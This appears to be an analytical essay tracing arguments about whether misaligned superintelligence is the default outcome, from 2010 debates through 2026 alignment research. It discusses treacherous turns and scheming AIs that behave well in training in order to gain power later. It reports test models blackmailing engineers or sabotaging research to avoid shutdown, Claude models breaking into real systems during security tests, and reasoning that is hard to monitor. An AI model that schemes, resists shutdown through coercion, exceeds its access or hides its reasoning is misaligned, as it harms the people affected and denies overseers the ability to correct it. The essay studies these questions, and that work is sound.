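The Singularity Institute's summary from this period, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), was fairly restrained. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", that human survival requires scarce resources that AIs may have other uses for. They also argued that a broad range of AI designs could seem safe at first and cause human extinction later, partly because an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful. But they didn't see it as their job to predict whether things would go well or badly.

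They also listed five ideas about Friendly AI:

1. People may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even though they can't guarantee the results.
2. Computer chips are predictable enough for such a guarantee to survive a million changes to the AI's code.
3. Most goals should be stable, so the challenge is to select, from an enormous space of possible minds, an AI that prefers to be Friendly.
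4. Human values are extremely complicated, so the AI may have to learn them by studying people.
5. The AI must allow for moral progress, since one with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

These ideas describe a hopeful research programme. The best-known step-by-step case for disaster came from a critic, Ben Goertzel, who had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and was still an adviser. In a 2010 essay, republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. After he announced his own AI project, a number of commenters had told him that he would do so.

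Goertzel could find no clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, so he constructed one from his discussions and reading. It had four parts:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AI with roughly human values is likely to diverge quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
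3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI that takes off is provably Friendly, it will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

He accepted that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. A natural objection to the first premise is that builders don't pick minds at random, but he did not raise it. He doubted the other three premises, and wrote that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

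Goertzel disputed the fragility of human values, arguing that they have changed a great deal over history, exist in many forms and seem fairly robust. This is a good answer to the second premise as he worded it, which is about values drifting after they are installed. But Yudkowsky's 2009 claim was about values with a part missing from the start. Human societies have changed their values while keeping boredom, conscious experience and much else, so their history is weak evidence about a mind that lacks one of these.

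Goertzel thought that AI could wipe out humanity, but he was more worried about nasty people misusing early systems. Instead of requiring a proof, he proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, studying their ethics as well as their abilities, and using the results to decide what to do next. He thought there would be time for this because a takeoff was very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He named Bostrom as one of the thinkers who knew the Institute's view well but did not accept the Scary Idea.

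### Whether a superintelligence would misread its goal

Loosemore went further, because he thought the usual disaster stories were incoherent. One story he criticized has an AI meant to make people happy force everybody onto a dopamine drip. He argued that if a person proposed this as a route to universal happiness, most people would take it as a sign of insanity. He found it inconsistent to suppose that an AI could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence requires the drip.

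The 2006 chapter had partly answered this. Yudkowsky thought that people might one day write code that "cares if we have written the wrong code", but he didn't think it would happen automatically, and he worried that this code could contain mistakes too. For example, an AI whose goal was to make its programmers satisfied with their code might rewrite their brains until they were.

Loosemore identified a weakness in the brain-rewriting story. He asked why an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts doesn't check before it rewires their brains. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming, without saying so, that the AI values efficiency above everything else, and thought designers could simply rank efficiency lower.

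Whether Yudkowsky or Loosemore is right depends on how the builders write the check. If the AI's goal is to have satisfied programmers, Yudkowsky needs no extra assumption about efficiency, because rewiring the programmers' brains and asking their permission are both ways to achieve it. If the check is a firm rule against acting without approval, Loosemore is right that the AI would have to ask first. The builders would then have to define approval so that it excludes consent from a frightened, deceived or drugged programmer, and make the AI keep the rule as it improved itself. Because such a check is itself a special precaution, the weak reading would stand even if Loosemore were right about it.

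Loosemore's second argument was that the disaster stories assumed a rigid logical system that pursues a goal statement literally and never doubts its own conclusions, an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought a real superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague and its reasoning fallible. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints together determine the system's behaviour, so that no single badly worded goal could control it. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people were examples of the other kind.

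This is a version of the objection that builders don't draw minds at random, because it considers only designs that could work. It gives some reason to doubt stories in which everything depends on one sentence of code. But the seven billion examples all have human brains, with the shared equipment Yudkowsky had described, so they show that such a mind *can* have decent values, not that it usually would. Flexible goals are also dangerous, since after enough revisions nobody may be able to tell what they will become. And an AI can doubt its conclusions about how to reach a goal without doubting the goal.

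### "Is the default outcome doom?"

Bostrom titled a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "Is the default outcome doom?" The book brought the argument to a much larger audience. He argued from three premises that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that it could have almost any final goal, and that nearly any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources without limit. Since people are made of useful atoms and depend on many other resources, he concluded that humanity could easily become extinct.

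"Could easily" is a weaker claim than "probably", but Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more pessimistic than his 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". In the paper, he wrote that a goal like calculating pi was "probably" easier to build than a humane one. In the book, he dropped the "probably" and inferred that the first superintelligence might well have some such goal "absent a special effort", which is the weak reading. He moved towards the strong reading in the preface, where he wrote that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, but that controlling it "looks quite difficult" and they would probably get only one chance.

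Much of the rest of the chapter concerns builders who do make an effort, and two parts of it answer Goertzel and Loosemore fairly directly. Bostrom imagined an AI that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in their brains, and a reader who objects that a superintelligence must know this isn't what anybody meant. He replied that it may well know, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code. This reply answers Loosemore's charge of incoherence, because the AI isn't mistaken about what its makers wanted. The reply doesn't show that builders couldn't make "do what we meant" the goal.

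Bostrom's other answer was an objection to the whole plan of studying early AIs and trusting those that behave well. Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard in 2003 that an AI with a bad goal would appear to work until it could win a fight with people, and Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If he was right, good behaviour from an AI clever enough to plan such a deception is weak evidence that it is safe. Goertzel's toddler AIs would probably be too simple to deceive anybody, but for the same reason their good behaviour might be little guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

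## The claim after language models, 2022 to 2026

The early examples of unfriendly AI seem to involve machines that get human values wrong, such as the one that fills the solar system with smiley faces. Language models don't usually make that kind of mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could explain why nobody would want a solar system full of smiley faces, and it usually did what people meant by a loosely worded request. So people asked whether Yudkowsky and MIRI had been wrong, and if so, about what.

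Yudkowsky was still as pessimistic as before in 2022. In a post that year, quoted by Barnett (2023) in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he said he was not asking for an AI with perfect values. He thought present techniques could not even deliver "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1". This is the strong reading of the default claim, and its standard for AI is much lower than that of his 2009 essay, in which the loss of a single human value could ruin the future.

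### Knowing, specifying and wanting

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thought that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic. His argument depends on separating three achievements that people tend to run together:

- Understanding: the AI knows what people value.
- Specification: people have something they can consult that says how good an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
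- Motivation: the AI tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding and had always thought motivation was hard. But he argued that MIRI had also treated specification as hard, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving it. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good, and they can check the answer. He expected later models, which would handle images as well as text, to serve as an adequate "human value function".

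He had plenty of evidence that MIRI's writers once worried about specification. In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its head, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

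MIRI's side replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument, which was about making an AI care. Soares cited his paper on value learning, whose abstract supports him with the statement that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". But the abstract of an earlier version, Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, opens by emphasizing a different problem. The machine "will act as programmed", but the formal specification could fit human intentions poorly. The two abstracts are compatible, and together they suggest that Soares had both problems in mind.

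Soares had a better reply. He argued that ordinary moral competence is the wrong test. He accepted that a model could work out what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part, he said, is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and answers to everyday dilemmas don't show which concepts those are.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference might matter. Suppose a model judges plans correctly except for one in a million, a terrible plan that it rates as wonderful. Someone who asks about a few hundred plans will probably never see a mistake. A superintelligence that searches a trillion plans for the highest score will come across about a million of these mistakes, and may well choose one. Whether a real model has errors like this, and whether they would score higher than the best good plans, is an empirical question.

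Barnett answered that if ordinary people can identify what is worth optimising, GPT-4 nearly can too, and that if they can't, the standard is unreasonable. He asked for something people can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this only loosely tested the ability he had in mind.

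Soares also said he had stressed the fragility of values partly because it was the easiest first step for most audiences. His own best guess was that builders should point the AI at people's values indirectly rather than describe them. He put the whole job of choosing what to aim at below 20% of the problem, which a reader of his talks could hardly have known.

### What the texts of 2001 to 2004 support

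The early texts clearly support Yudkowsky and Soares on the question of understanding. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a more powerful AI to be better at learning what Friendliness is, and thought nearly all the danger lay in whether it would want to learn. In his mannequin example of May 2003, the AI behaves well until it calculates that it can win a fight, and it could hardly behave well without knowing what people would object to. Bostrom's messages of 1998 and 1999 had already distinguished knowing what is good from wanting it.

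In the same texts, Yudkowsky also treated specification as hard. In 2001 he wrote that the mental machinery behind people's moral arguments is far harder to duplicate than the part they argue about. Language models have since learned much of what that machinery produces from human writing. His 2004 objection to ten commandments also concerns specification, and in the same essay he listed choosing something nice for the AI to do as one of three problems, ranking it midway in difficulty. This makes it hard to argue that specification was only ever a small remainder of the problem.

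The claim that "it was always about what the AI wants" is right as a reply to people who think Yudkowsky expected an ignorant superintelligence, but it is too strong as a history of his views. Barnett is right about specification, though his evidence comes mostly from 2007 to 2017, when MIRI's writers used stories about genies and enchanted brooms to explain the problem to newcomers.

The clearest mistake was about timing. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If machines learn English only just before they become superintelligent, nobody has time to use that ability to make them safe. But models have understood English very well for several years without controlling the Earth. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted this and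 that it changed some of their expectations.

Language models have weakened the case for the default claim mainly by undermining one use of the complexity-of-value claim. Human values do have many parts, but builders don't have to list them, since a model can learn most of them from text. Barnett concluded that complexity rules out only "extremely naive approaches". However, a model that has learned human values may still not be motivated by them. A defender of MIRI's position explained this difficulty well in the same debate: reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but not when it has the wrong preferences. This overstates the contrast a little, because developers do correct a model when its preferences cause bad behaviour in training, though they can't correct a preference that never shows.

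### Many goals, one behaviour

The old mind-variety claim was about all possible minds, and the natural objection was that builders don't draw minds at random. The modern version is about training. Developers repeatedly adjust a language model's billions of internal numbers so that its outputs score better, rather than writing a goal into it. Many different goals would lead to the same high-scoring outputs, so training can't distinguish between them.

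In a published exchange with Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of a child whose parents punish him for stealing a cookie. The child might learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Since a five-year-old gets caught every time, the punishments fit both rules equally well. Alexander thought the child might settle on "never steal" and keep to it for life. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had believed in shaping people this way and had failed to produce the New Soviet Human. The Soviet example shows that training people is hard, but Alexander's argument only requires that some people learn "never steal", and plenty of adults don't steal when nobody is looking.

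The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the thought into a counting argument in his report "Scheming AIs" (2023). A schemer, in his sense, is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. His argument runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because good behaviour now serves its plans.
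3. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well.
4. Other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer merely give the possibility substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. They took a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, such problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all of those right and do anything whatever on the rest is

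19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), or about 10^430,096,561.

Almost all of these functions fail on new problems. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would be useless outside its 992 examples, but it generalised.

Belrose and Pope cited experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions, so training doesn't avoid them merely because they are impossible to represent. The experimenters rewarded a network for failing on data outside its training set, and got networks that were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training, starting among the same possible networks, reached 98.5%. It misses the bad networks even though they are often very close to the good one.

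They concluded that a count is not evidence about probability unless the options are equally likely, and that there is no good reason to think they are here. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 wrong goals and one right goal all fit the training data, and that training favours the right goal over each wrong one by a factor of *k*. The chance of getting the right goal is then k / (k + 1,000), which is about 0.1% if *k* is 1, 50% if *k* is 1,000, and 99% if *k* is 100,000. All the disagreement is about *k*, and knowing the number of wrong goals does little to settle it.

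Defenders of the counting argument mostly accepted this and said they had never meant a plain count. In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a count weighted by simplicity still gives a bad result. Training favours simple functions, which is why networks learn to add. But it takes more words to specify that the goal is helpfulness than to let the goal be whatever happens to be there. Once an AI can scheme, every goal fits the training data equally well, since an AI with any goal has a reason to give the right answers until training is over.

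Byrnes's second point explains why addition may be a poor model for goals. Developers can see when a network can't add because it fails on new problems, but a schemer passes those too. Byrnes granted that if scheming is ruled out for some other reason, counting provides negligible evidence for doom, so his defence covers only AIs that understand their own situation well enough to plan around training.

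Another reader objected that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting. Someone who had predicted trouble before those methods existed would have been right. Researchers may likewise find methods that prevent scheming, but they could recover from early failures with overfitting, and under the power premise they can't recover from early failures with superintelligence.

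An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the discussion, supports both sides. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. This is a real case of a wrong goal that fits the training perfectly. The fix required somebody to think of moving the coin, but moving it in only a couple of per cent of the training games was enough, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new games.

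Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", which is lower than their argument supports. Showing that an argument for scheming fails doesn't show that scheming is improbable. To support that further claim, they relied on brief remarks, such as that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. That reason was weaker for models that reason in writing, since they can write down each step and build on it.

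They also doubted that a trained system has an inner goal in any sense that matters. In their example, a hospital's software generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argued that it would never blackmail the management to avoid lawsuits. With enough plans to choose from, it would instead pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. This is a fair reply to fears of scheming, but patients would still go without surgery. The failure is much like that of Yudkowsky's mannequins, where a measure that worked on ordinary cases goes wrong under a thorough search.

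### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. This is at least as blunt as any earlier version of the strong reading, and it covers every builder, however careful. In 2004 Yudkowsky allowed an exception for somebody who rises to the challenge, and all that remains of it is the condition about methods.

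Much of the argument would have been familiar to readers of SL4. In it, the AI kills people because it would use the world for something else, it behaves until it can win, and nobody gets a second attempt. The complaint that AI's makers don't understand what they are making is also old. Yudkowsky had worried since at least 2003 about people who would produce an AI by brute force, and he could now point to an industry that worked more or less that way.

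In the early texts, somebody usually chooses the wrong goal, such as proving a theorem, producing smiles or following ten commandments. The book gives a new account, in which the wrong goal comes from training and nobody chooses it. Developers grow an AI by training it, and it ends up with drives that went along with good performance, just as natural selection "trained" people to reproduce and got a species that uses contraception. The book's online material explains why an AI would want anything other than what its makers trained it to want with a modern form of the mind-variety claim: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training".

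Yudkowsky had also reversed his remedy. In 2001 he opposed bans and wanted Friendly AI soon, whereas the book calls for an international halt. The change follows from his belief that every team will fail, which leaves no reason to want a careful team to build AI first.

Some reviewers complained that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a falsifiable theory. They took its central thesis to be that AIs trained by today's methods will be utterly alien, and asked what observation of today's AIs supports it. The complaint is a strong one against the book's evolution analogy, because developers can test a model, look inside it, explain things to it and train it again, while natural selection involves no such inspection or explanation. However, a theory about AIs that can defeat everyone is bound to be hard to test on weaker ones, although the parts about training can be tested now.

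Carlsmith objected more specifically that alien motives needn't be fatal. Image classifiers misclassify doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, which suggests that they don't see as people do, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses. An AI's motives might be similarly strange and still lead it to turn down chances to seize power. This directly challenges the fragility of value, because the AI would only have to get this one thing right, not every human value. Carlsmith was more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but shared their alarm at having to rely on such motives in AIs more capable than people.

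Other critics split the argument into stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply. Five stages at 50% come to about 3%. Defenders of the book call this the multi-stage fallacy. If the stages tend to happen together, each becomes much more likely once the earlier ones have happened, and the product is too low. At 80% per stage, the total is about 33%. The multiplication is valid as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, so the method alone doesn't settle the dispute.

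### What training has achieved so far

By late 2025, even some people worried about AI thought well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on ideal reflection over those of a median human, though he thought it was a close call. He was still very worried about future models.

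The most detailed test of whether training instils the intended values comes from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and behaviour that it wants its models to have, and warns that a model's behaviour might not always match. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to know what kind of training closes the gap. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did such things 22% of the time on average. They then gave copies of it different further training. (A token is a word or part of one.)

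| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas much like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows come closest to an experiment on the modern mind-variety claim. In both, every training example shows the model making the right choice in a situation like the test. When the examples showed little more than the choice, the model mostly failed to learn the intended lesson, so correct behaviour in the examples did not settle what it would learn. Adding reasons to the answers narrowed the possibilities a great deal. That is hard to explain if nearly everything a model could learn that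 fits its training is bad and developers cannot steer between the possibilities.

The last row matters more for the strong reading because there the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The effect carried over to cases where the model itself had to act, and this model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test had lowered the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere, which is dangerous because it hides the problem. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate went back up to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution.

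They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In their best mix, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. After this training, a model's answers matched the intended values more closely when it was asked what Claude thinks than when it was asked what it thinks itself. This result bears directly on the Barnett dispute. If the model's reports about itself are any guide, it shows the old gap between knowing values and wanting them on a small scale.

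Kutasov and colleagues called all this only part of a solution. They didn't claim it would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and their audits couldn't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations. The experiments therefore count against the idea that sincere efforts achieve nothing, but they provide little evidence about a machine that could defeat its makers.

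A newer result suggests the same thing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on a test the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could work only on faults people could already measure, and the strong reading is mostly about faults that nobody notices.

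Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had a less encouraging experience. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious method also generalised badly and finding better ones took a lot of trial and error, but it suggests that the better methods haven't solved the problem in practice. It supports the weak reading fairly well, since good behaviour in new situations seems to take deliberate work. It also gives the strong reading some support, because competent people are doing that work and still often fall short.

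The indifference claim has some evidence of its own. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards during security tests, broke into real computer systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar case in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". Neither fault involves malice, and harming people as a by-product of a task is the pattern Yudkowsky and Bostrom described. However, these models weren't trying to take the world's resources, and people discovered what had happened and could respond.

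It is less certain that people will keep finding out. So far developers have caught many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Goertzel's plan to study early AIs and learn from their mistakes works only while those mistakes are visible, so it depends on tools like these.
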